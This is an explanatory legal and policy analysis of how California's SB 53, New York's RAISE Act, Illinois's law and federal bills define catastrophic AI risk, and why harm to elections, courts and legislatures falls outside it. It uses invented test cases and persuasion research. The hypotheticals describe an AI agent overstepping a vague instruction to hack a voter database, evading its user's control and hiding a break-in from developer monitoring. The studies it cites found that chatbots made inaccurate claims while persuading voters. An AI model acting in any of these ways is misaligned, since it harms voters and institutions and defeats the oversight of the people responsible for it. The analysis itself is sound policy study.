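# Harms to Elections, Courts and Legislatures under Frontier AI Catastrophe Laws

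## What the frontier AI laws count as a catastrophe

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, because those models could contribute to a disaster. California passed the first such state law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. Several bills in Congress borrow from these laws. The state laws all rely on one defined term, "catastrophic risk", which depends on how many people a model might help kill or injure and how much property it might help destroy.

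People use the word "catastrophe" more loosely than the frontier AI laws define it. Suppose that on the weekend before a close election for governor, someone uses an advanced model to write several hundred thousand text messages. Each is sent in the name of the recipient's county clerk and gives a wrong address for the polling place. Thousands of voters queue outside locked schools. Judges extend voting hours in some counties and refuse in others, the winning margin is smaller than the number of people who complained, and for two months the state has no governor whom both parties recognize. This would almost certainly not be a catastrophe under SB 53. Nobody dies or goes to hospital. The direct cost, mostly overtime and lawyers, is tens of millions of dollars, far below the statutory figure of $1 billion. Sending out false polling addresses is also not on the statute's list of things a model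 must have done.

The state has suffered institutional harm, meaning damage to a public body's ability to do its job, to the integrity of its procedure, or to public acceptance of its decisions. A county election office's ability to do its job is damaged if it spends October answering thousands of machine-written records requests and mails its absentee ballots late. Procedure can suffer even when the work is on time and the result is right. For example, a judge who rules for the correct party by relying on a fake precedent generated by a model has decided the case improperly. An office can also do everything properly and still lose public acceptance if a fake recording of an election official persuades the losing side that an accurate count was rigged.

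### Whom SB 53 covers and what the label triggers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties.

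Nearly all of the duties depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the statute defines as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. It must also review the framework every year.

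Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months.

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm covers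 a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". So a developer that discovered its model had written the polling-place messages would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

Two further rules have the same limit. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but this ban would not cover a false statement about a model's effect on elections. A separate ban covers false statements by large developers about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The act also protects employees with safety responsibilities if they report a breach of its disclosure rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The maximum civil penalty is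 $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators.

What the definition leaves out matters to the law's purpose, even though these are mostly duties to disclose and the penalty is small for companies of this size. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma": legislators may entrench bad policy if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The law makes companies produce evidence about AI risks, which can inform later policy. But companies need only produce evidence about catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, so if models are damaging elections or courts, California will have to learn of it some other way.

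### The definition, part by part

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to losses of a certain size, arising in a certain way. A risk can meet this definition before any harm occurs, and companies have to assess such risks in advance.

The conduct requirement limits the definition to incidents in which the model does at least one of these things:

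- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list includes no election offense, forgery, impersonation or perjury, and the only kind of fraud on it is theft by false pretense. The human oversight condition narrows coverage further, because a campaign consultant who directs a model message by message is supervising it in a fairly ordinary sense.

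To meet the severity requirement, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count, because the committee's analysis lists loss of equity value among the exclusions.

The deaths, injuries or losses must also arise from a single incident. The act's definitions do not include "incident". The word could presumably mean one attack or a campaign of many attacks, and which meaning applies matters a good deal whenever harm comes in small amounts from many places.

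The act does not define "materially contribute" either. The phrase suggests that the model need not be the sole cause, so a developer could not avoid responsibility merely because a human criminal was also to blame, but the act does not say how much the model must contribute. The act uses the same phrase to exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type.

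A risk has to meet all of these requirements. Adding election interference to the conduct list would change little by itself, because an election crisis that injured nobody would still have to cause $1 billion in property losses. Lowering the financial threshold would not be enough either if the model's conduct were still not on the list.

### The dangers the drafters had in mind

The legislature's findings, printed at the head of the act, refer to catastrophic risks from malicious uses and from malfunctions, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". These examples closely match the conduct list. The word "including" leaves room for other dangers, but the findings do not mention elections, courts or legislatures.

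The legislative history gives only weak support for the view that lobbying removed a broader idea of catastrophe from SB 53. The bill replaced SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 had a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes how amendments in 2025 narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. It also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, and added the exclusions for public information, equity value and federal activity.

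None of the changes on the committee's list concerns elections or public institutions. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold at more than 100 deaths, and the final act widened coverage by lowering it to 50. Most likely, SB 53 was about weapons, hacking and runaway models from the start, and nobody had to negotiate institutional harm out of the bill.

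There is a reasonable case for defining a catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses, because outsiders can count them. A company deciding whether it must file a report within 15 days needs a test it can apply quickly, and "damage to public acceptance of an election" would be hard, perhaps impossible, to apply that way. The legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to review some of the act's definitions every year, and asked for definitions that are simple to apply and that people other than the developer can verify.

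That yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department uses it to recommend which models and companies the law should cover as the technology changes. The legislature can amend the definition of catastrophic risk at any time, but the act does not provide for a regular review of whether 50 casualties and $1 billion are still the right things to measure.

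### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment of March 2026 adopted California's structure, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The change made little difference for institutional harm, because both versions set their thresholds in casualties and money.

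Some differences from California remain. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and may qualify the report by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from a risk and insurance publisher.

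Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. This requirement takes enforcement well beyond California's law and restores the kind of check that California had dropped. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency administers the law, much as California's Office of Emergency Services receives that state's incident reports. These agencies are sensible recipients for reports of a chemical release or an attack on the power grid, but an election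 official or a chief judge would be a more natural recipient for reports of institutional harm.

### The wording reaches Congress

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, took up the states' approach but changed the definition of catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require the deaths, injuries or property damage to arise from a single incident, so a regulator could arguably add up losses from many separate events over months. The draft also no longer required actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, though it left out the category for models that deceive their developers.

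The single-incident requirement returned within weeks in the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors included Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill went to committee on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows SB 53 almost phrase for phrase, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property, the same single-incident requirement, and the same crimes. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". It also restores deceptive models to the critical safety incidents and makes theft of model weights or loss of control reportable whether or not anyone is hurt. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention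 elections.

The omission would have mattered more in that bill than in California's law. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to judge whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The same test appeared in the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition compares all of a model's benefits with only some of its harms. Harm to an election or a court would not count unless the model also threatened mass casualties or enormous property loss.

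By autumn the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds had become something of a default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had supported SB 53, used them in a confidential proposal for Congress that Politico obtained. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the proposal, the thresholds would determine when the government could block a model.

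Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but a much longer list of dangers, including threats to critical infrastructure and "serious erosions of civil liberties and competition". This still doesn't refer to elections, but it shows that a bill limited to the largest models can cover more than deaths and property damage.

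Three newer proposals were under discussion at the start of December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the bills rather than their definitions of risk, so it is unclear from their account whether any of the three would count harm to an election as a catastrophe.

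Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, names threats to "public safety, critical infrastructure, national security, and the systems we all depend on" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those systems might well include elections and courts, but a press release has no legal force. The bills' treatment of state law may matter more. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could add institutional harm to its own statute even if Congress did not.

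## Four test cases read against the statutes

Anyone who wants SB 53 to cover harm to elections, courts and legislatures needs to know which parts of its definition of catastrophic risk exclude that harm now. The four invented cases below fall outside different parts of the definition. Each involves a frontier model from a developer that SB 53 covers and damage to a public institution, but no deaths.

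In the persuasion case, a political consultancy uses a frontier model to run 4,000 fake online personas during a close race for governor. Some pose as nurses, veterans or parents at particular schools. Staff choose the themes each morning, and the model writes the posts and carries on the conversations. The personas spread a false story about one candidate, who loses by 3,000 votes, and nobody can tell whether the story changed the result.

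In the voter-roll case, a campaign volunteer tells an AI agent (a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself) to find out how well the state protects its voter registration records, then goes away for the weekend. The agent breaks into the database and overwrites the addresses of 90,000 voters. On election day the lists at polling places are wrong, and eleven counties postpone voting by a week.

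In the court-filings case, no single user causes the harm. Over eight months, several hundred people without lawyers and a few small law firms use the same model to draft 6,000 motions and briefs for one busy trial court. Many of the filings cite precedents that do not exist. Clerks and judges start checking every citation, and by the end, the wait for an ordinary civil hearing is five months longer.

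In the constituent-letters case, a trade association uses a model to write 200,000 letters to state legislators from constituents who do not exist. The letters oppose a bill to pay for stronger river levees. Each includes a name, a street in the right district and a different reason for objecting. Several legislators change their minds, and the bill loses by two votes.

### Where each case fails

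Only the voter-roll case meets the conduct requirement. Nobody was supervising the agent. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", but breaking into a government database and overwriting its records would surely be one. The agent may also have evaded its user's control, a separate item on the list, but the volunteer's instruction was so vague that it is hard to say what control there was to evade.

The result depends heavily on the volunteer's absence. If the volunteer had sat at the screen and approved each step, the human oversight condition would have excluded the same intrusion from the listed conduct. A closely supervised attack on an election could therefore fail the conduct requirement even if it did more damage than an unsupervised one. An honest mistake might also fail it. If the state had used the agent to remove duplicate entries and it had deleted the records of 90,000 real voters,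 the agent would have had permission to be in the database, and "cyberattack" would be a strained word for the deletion.

The other three cases fail the conduct requirement for two reasons: inventing personas, precedents or constituents is not among the listed conduct, and people direct the work. Small changes to the facts could change that result. An unsupervised agent that threatened county clerks until they refused to certify a count might be committing extortion, depending on how state criminal law defines it. One that sued people over invented debts and collected the money might be committing theft by false pretense.

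The item on evading control is broader because it does not mention any particular crime. If the trade association had told its agent to stop after 500 letters and the agent had found a way to keep sending them, sending the extra letters would meet the conduct requirement, even if each one looked harmless.

These readings also apply in New York, because the final text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same conduct list. The statute's list includes extortion, though the summary in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, omits it.

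All four cases fail the severity requirement because, as described, none of them injures anybody. The act's inconsistent wording leaves some room to argue about what counts as an injury. In AGORA's copy, the rules on critical safety incidents use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk uses only "serious injury". A lawyer could argue that the legislature left out "physical" on purpose, and that severe psychiatric illness among harassed election workers would count. The argument would still need more than 50 such people, and the persuasion case would still fail the conduct requirement.

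The single-incident requirement matters most in the court-filings case. Several hundred litigants who have never met filed over eight months, and their filings are hard to describe as one incident even though the litigants used the same model. The letters came from one organization in one campaign, so they are probably a single incident. The persuasion case is less clear because the operation had one director but consisted of thousands of conversations.

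None of the exclusions decides a case by itself. For example, the exclusion for publicly accessible information would not cover an invented precedent, because the precedent is not available anywhere else, at least until someone cites it.

| Element of the definition | Persuasion case | Voter-roll case | Court-filings case | Constituent-letters case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct requirement | Fails: conduct not on the list, and staff direct the model | Met: unsupervised cyberattack | Fails: conduct not on the list, and litigants do the filing | Fails: conduct not on the list, and the association directs the model |
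| Severity: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Fails: none | Fails: none | Fails: none | Fails: none |
| Severity: more than $1 billion in property | Fails: about $20 million, if public costs count | Fails: about $85 million, if public costs count | Fails: about $53 million, if legal costs count | Fails: about $400,000, if staff time counts |
| Single-incident requirement | Arguable | Met | Probably fails | Probably met |
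| Material contribution | No qualifying loss to contribute to | No qualifying loss to contribute to | No qualifying loss to contribute to | No qualifying loss to contribute to |
| Catastrophic risk on these facts? | No | No | No | No |

### Whether the cost of an election is a loss of property

The dollar figures in the table are invented, like the cases, but they are meant to be generous. In the persuasion case, a recount and the lawsuits that follow cost $20 million. In the voter-roll case, a second day of voting in eleven counties costs $40 million, rebuilding and checking the database $15 million, and the lawyers $30 million. The voter-roll costs total $85 million, which is less than a tenth of the threshold.

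At five hours each, the 6,000 court filings take 30,000 hours of public employees' time, or $4.5 million at $150 an hour. If each filing also costs the opposing side $8,000 in fees, that adds $48 million. Reading the 200,000 letters at three minutes each takes legislative staff 10,000 hours, or $400,000 at $40 an hour.

For total losses to pass the $1 billion mark, each bad filing would have to cost more than $166,000, and each letter more than $5,000. Rerunning a statewide election might not be enough either, because in a state with 20 million registered voters it would have to cost more than $50 per registered voter.

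Even these sums depend on counting public spending as "damage to, or loss of, property", which is doubtful because that phrase does not include "costs" or "economic loss". Money is property, and a county that pays for a second election has less of it, but the county gets the poll workers' labor in return, as it did the first time. The clearest property damage in the voter-roll case is to the database itself, presumably measured by the price of restoring the records from a backup.

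Two decent arguments support the other side. The legislature excluded one kind of purely financial loss, the fall in value of equity, which it would hardly have needed to do if purely financial losses never counted. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. A court could rule either way on whether emergency public spending counts, but it would seldom have to decide, because the sums are so far below $1 billion.

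The main losses to these institutions are even harder to classify as property. The act defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which broadens the term without explaining what it covers. Intangible property ordinarily means things someone can own, such as a patent or a bank balance. Nobody owns an accurate voter roll or a court's reputation for getting the law right in that sense. A voter turned away from a polling place also loses something important that isn't property.

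### Market losses after a forged ruling

Harm to an institution can most easily reach a billion dollars through a fall in financial markets. Suppose a forged appeal ruling seems to cancel a large company's main patent, and the company's shares lose $30 billion in value before anyone spots the forgery. None of that loss counts under SB 53, because the statute excludes lost equity value.

The New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026), the provision as it will stand in the state's code from January 2027, also excludes the loss of value of equity, in almost identical words. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act puts the exclusion in its definition of property. In all three texts, property can be intangible, but a fall in share prices does not count.

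The exclusion covers only equity, though, and government bonds are debt. They are also intangible property. If a forged election result made a state appear to have no lawful government, investors might well sell its bonds. A 1.5% drop in the value of $80 billion of bonds is a $1.2 billion loss, which is over the threshold, and none of the three texts expressly excludes it.

The drop might not count as "damage to, or loss of" the bonds. Investors would still hold the same bonds, with the same payments due, and the price might recover by Monday. A developer would argue that the legislature excluded equity because paper losses can reverse, and that the same reasoning applies to debt. An investor who sold at the bottom would have a stronger claim to have lost property than one who kept the bonds.

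The bond case must also meet the conduct requirement, and forging an election result is not on the list. It could qualify if an unsupervised agent broke into the state's election website to post the false result, because that would be a cyberattack. Damage to an institution could therefore become a catastrophe through property loss alone, but this route would require an unsupervised break-in, a large fall in the price of something other than shares, and a court willing to treat that fall as a loss of property.

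### If people riot, or a levee breaks

A better argument that SB 53 already covers some institutional harm is that such harm could lead to people getting hurt. The definition concerns risk, so it can apply before anyone is injured. If a developer can foresee that its model might wreck an election, and that this might lead to riots in which more than 50 people are seriously injured, the developer may already have a catastrophic risk to assess.

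This argument has some force in the voter-roll case. Suppose riots break out in three cities on the night of the postponed vote and 70 people are seriously injured. The conduct requirement is met, and the injuries now meet the severity requirement. The act also requires that the injuries arise from a single incident involving the model, and on a natural reading that incident is the break-in. But the act doesn't define "incident", so a court could treat each riot as a separate incident and find that the requirement isn't met.

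Material contribution is a more serious difficulty. The model changed addresses in a database, and other people then chose to throw bottles. They may also have been reacting to a politician's speech or to the police. SB 53 does not specify how much the model must have contributed to the harm, and proving its share is a separate problem. New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer could also argue that riots after a clerical failure are too remote to be "foreseeable and material", although this would be less convincing in a year when election offices were already preparing for violence.

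The same riots would not make the risk catastrophic in the persuasion case, because running fake personas under a consultancy's direction is not on the conduct list. That would be true even if the personas' false story led to street fighting that put 500 people in hospital, which would meet the severity requirement ten times over.

The constituent-letters case could similarly end in property damage. Suppose a levee breaks two years after the levee bill fails, and the flood destroys $3 billion worth of houses. The property damage is well over the $1 billion threshold, but the model only wrote letters for people who asked for them, and the listed conduct doesn't include that. Even without the conduct requirement, it would be hard to show that the levee would have been rebuilt in time if the bill had passed.

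Three of the cases fall outside the law because they don't meet the conduct requirement, however bad the consequences become. The voter-roll case depends on the severity requirement, so a violent enough aftermath could bring it within the law. What would matter then is the number of serious injuries, not the number of people disenfranchised. An attack that disenfranchised 900 people and led to 55 serious injuries might qualify, while one that disenfranchised 90,000 and led to 45 would not.

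### What developers need not assess or report

Some of large developers' tests for dangerous capabilities will protect elections by accident. A model that can break into a voter database by itself could probably break into other systems, including ones where failure kills people, so a developer testing for unsupervised hacking should detect the ability used in the voter-roll case. SB 53 gives the developer no comparable reason to test how well a model can maintain 4,000 personas, how often it invents precedents, or whether it will write letters from constituents who do not exist.

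Under the incident-reporting rules, none of the four cases is reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized, but the voter-roll case could be reportable on other grounds. Under the act, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If the user had lost control of the agent and one poll worker had broken an arm in the resulting crush, the developer might have to report it. The developer might also have to report if the agent had hidden the break-in from the developer's monitoring, since that deception could show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such a report would be about a model evading its monitors, and an election official might learn little from it.

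The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have gone further by making loss of control reportable even without injury. The voter-roll case would have been reportable whenever the agent was out of control, though probably not if the volunteer had ordered the break-in. The other three cases involve no loss of control and would still not have been reportable.

That bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, this was the only way any federal actor could have restricted a frontier model on such grounds. The Secretary could not have used this power to halt the persona operation in the last week of the campaign, because fake personas did not pose a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition.

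Members of the public can also send reports under SB 53, so a county election official could report the voter-roll case to California through the portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency services office, Cal OES. But the act requires the reporting mechanism to include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the official would have few to give if no one was injured and no developer was deceived. The office may review reports from the public but does not have to.

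Starting in January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If all four test cases happened in one year, that summary could be accurate and mention none of them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Under the present definitions, more diligent reporting would not achieve that for harm to institutions.

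Employees are in a slightly better position. SB 53's whistleblower protection would not cover a safety researcher who told the attorney general about the persona operation, unless the developer had also broken the act's disclosure rules. But the act leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute. Running fake personas in an election might well be such a violation.

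The narrow definition also helps local governments. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 if they specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Because the harm in the persuasion case is not a catastrophic risk, a county that required developers to report election interference to it would have a good argument that SB 53 does not override its rule.

### The annual review and other ways to change the definition

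California's annual review is unlikely to close the gap, because it covers only which models and companies the law regulates. The California Department of Technology's web page for the first review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, quotes the three definitions under review, and the department invited comments on each. Commenters could also have raised elections in a space for optional input, but the department considers only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026.

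This review replaced a stronger power in an earlier version of the bill, which would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. The department can now only recommend changes to the legislature. Neither version required an official to assess whether the law was measuring the right harms.

In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued in September 2026, Governor Newsom separately asked for recommendations on amending the state's AI safety laws. The recommendations were to include a wider definition of critical safety incidents, covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". As background, the order cited reports of attempts to make bioweapons and of AI agents hacking other companies. It did not mention harm to elections, courts or legislatures.

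The recommendations followed in November. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If the legislature removed the injury condition for loss of control, the voter-roll case could become reportable in California, as it would have been under the July FRONTIER Act. The shutdown power might cover more cases, depending on what counts as an emergency. The press release does not say that a disrupted election would count, and its stated concerns are models that escape testing environments and models that design their successors.

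New York has left more room to extend its law. From 2028, a new office in its Department of Financial Services must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, which can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could conceivably ask developers for information about election interference or mass-produced court filings without waiting for the legislature. But such a rule would have to be consistent with the act's purpose, and the act's findings refer to catastrophic risks and public safety. A developer could cite those findings if it objected to reporting invented precedents.

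## Election harm: changed results, damaged procedure and misinformed voters

In the persuasion case, nobody can tell whether the fake personas' false story decided the race for governor. The claim that AI harmed that election could mean that AI changed who won, disrupted the voting process, or left voters believing something false. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

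Showing that AI changed an election's result requires estimating how the same election would have gone without it. That estimate depends on the winning margin, roughly how many voters the AI reached, and what share of them it swayed. Damage to procedure leaves records, such as whether a county mailed its absentee ballots on time, so the main difficulty is showing that AI caused it. Nobody has to show that the wrong person won. Romania's constitutional court, for example, annulled a presidential election in 2024 over the conduct of the campaign. For misinformed voters, the evidence is a false statement, an audience that saw it, and some sign that people believed it.

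Any of these three harms can happen without the others. If a chatbot gives 5,000 people the wrong registration deadline, it misinforms all of them and probably prevents some from voting, but the same candidate still wins if their support is split evenly between the candidates.

### How many votes have to change

Suppose 4,000,000 people vote and the winner leads by 8,000. Each voter who switches from the winner to the loser cuts the lead by two, so more than 4,000 must switch to reverse the result. If an AI campaign reached 200,000 voters, it would have to switch more than 2% of them, on balance, to do this.

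The words "on balance" are needed because persuasion can backfire. A campaign that wins over 7,000 people but drives 3,500 others to vote the opposite way has a net gain of 3,500 and still loses. The 2% is also a share of everyone reached, including people who already agreed. If half of the 200,000 already supported the campaign's candidate, more than 4% of the other 100,000 must change their minds.

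Changing the result through turnout takes twice as many people as persuading voters to switch sides. Getting a supporter to the polls or keeping an opponent at home changes the lead by only one vote, so the campaign would need to influence more than 8,000 people.

In the persuasion case, the winning margin was 3,000 votes, so more than 1,500 people must have switched. If each of the 4,000 personas talked with 30 different voters, the operation reached 120,000 people and needed to persuade just over 1.25% of them. An effect of that size is believable, but an ordinary opinion poll would be far too imprecise to detect it.

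Most persuasion research measures changes in how strongly people favor a candidate, rather than changes in votes. Researchers might ask people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (certain to support one candidate) to 100 (certain to support the other), then measure how far the average moves after a conversation. An average shift of four points could mean that everyone went from 20 to 24, which would change no votes, or that 4% of people went from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed put, which would change 4% of the votes. To know which is closer to the truth, researchers have to ask people how they would vote and, preferably, find out later how they did vote.

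### Persuasion in survey experiments

Two large studies of AI persuasion came out together in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science. In the Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. They recruited 2,306 Americans, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

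Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris conversation raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump conversation raised Trump's by 1.4 points. In Canada, the conversation in favor of Mark Carney raised his share by 5 points. The conversation in favor of his rival, Pierre Poilievre, raised Poilievre's share by about 7 points when the chatbot could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid them.

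Other figures from the same study are larger because they compare people who heard from opposing chatbots, and so combine the effects of both. By that measure, the effect on stated votes was 2 to 3 points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). A campaign whose opponents don't use the same tool should expect an effect closer to the smaller, before-and-after figures.

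The American chatbots also had instructions to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but they had no significant effect on how likely those supporters said they were to vote. People who talked with a chatbot on their own side rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive conditions moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The paper estimates that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people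 who initially disagreed.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of those facts were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, a model told to make up its evidence made more false claims but was not significantly more convincing. More likely, a model that produces 22 claims in a short conversation runs out of accurate ones. So a campaign that cares only about winning may misinform voters as a side effect, even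 if it changes too few votes to affect the result.

Chatbots in the Nature experiments also made false claims, although the researchers had told them to stay factual. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in every country. They also report that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. In the Science study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

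It is unclear whether chatbots persuade voters better than ordinary campaigning does. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point, and 404 Media describes the chatbot effect as four times that of video ads in 2016 and 2020. But those comparisons set new experiments against old estimates. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots side by side with real campaign ads on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found no consistent advantage for the chatbots. This direct test deserves more weight, although it measured opinions on policies, which may be easier to change than loyalty to a presidential candidate. Researchers also disagree on whether conversation itself makes a message more persuasive. The Science study found conversations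 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

The models had improved by 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with paid online workers, proven persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

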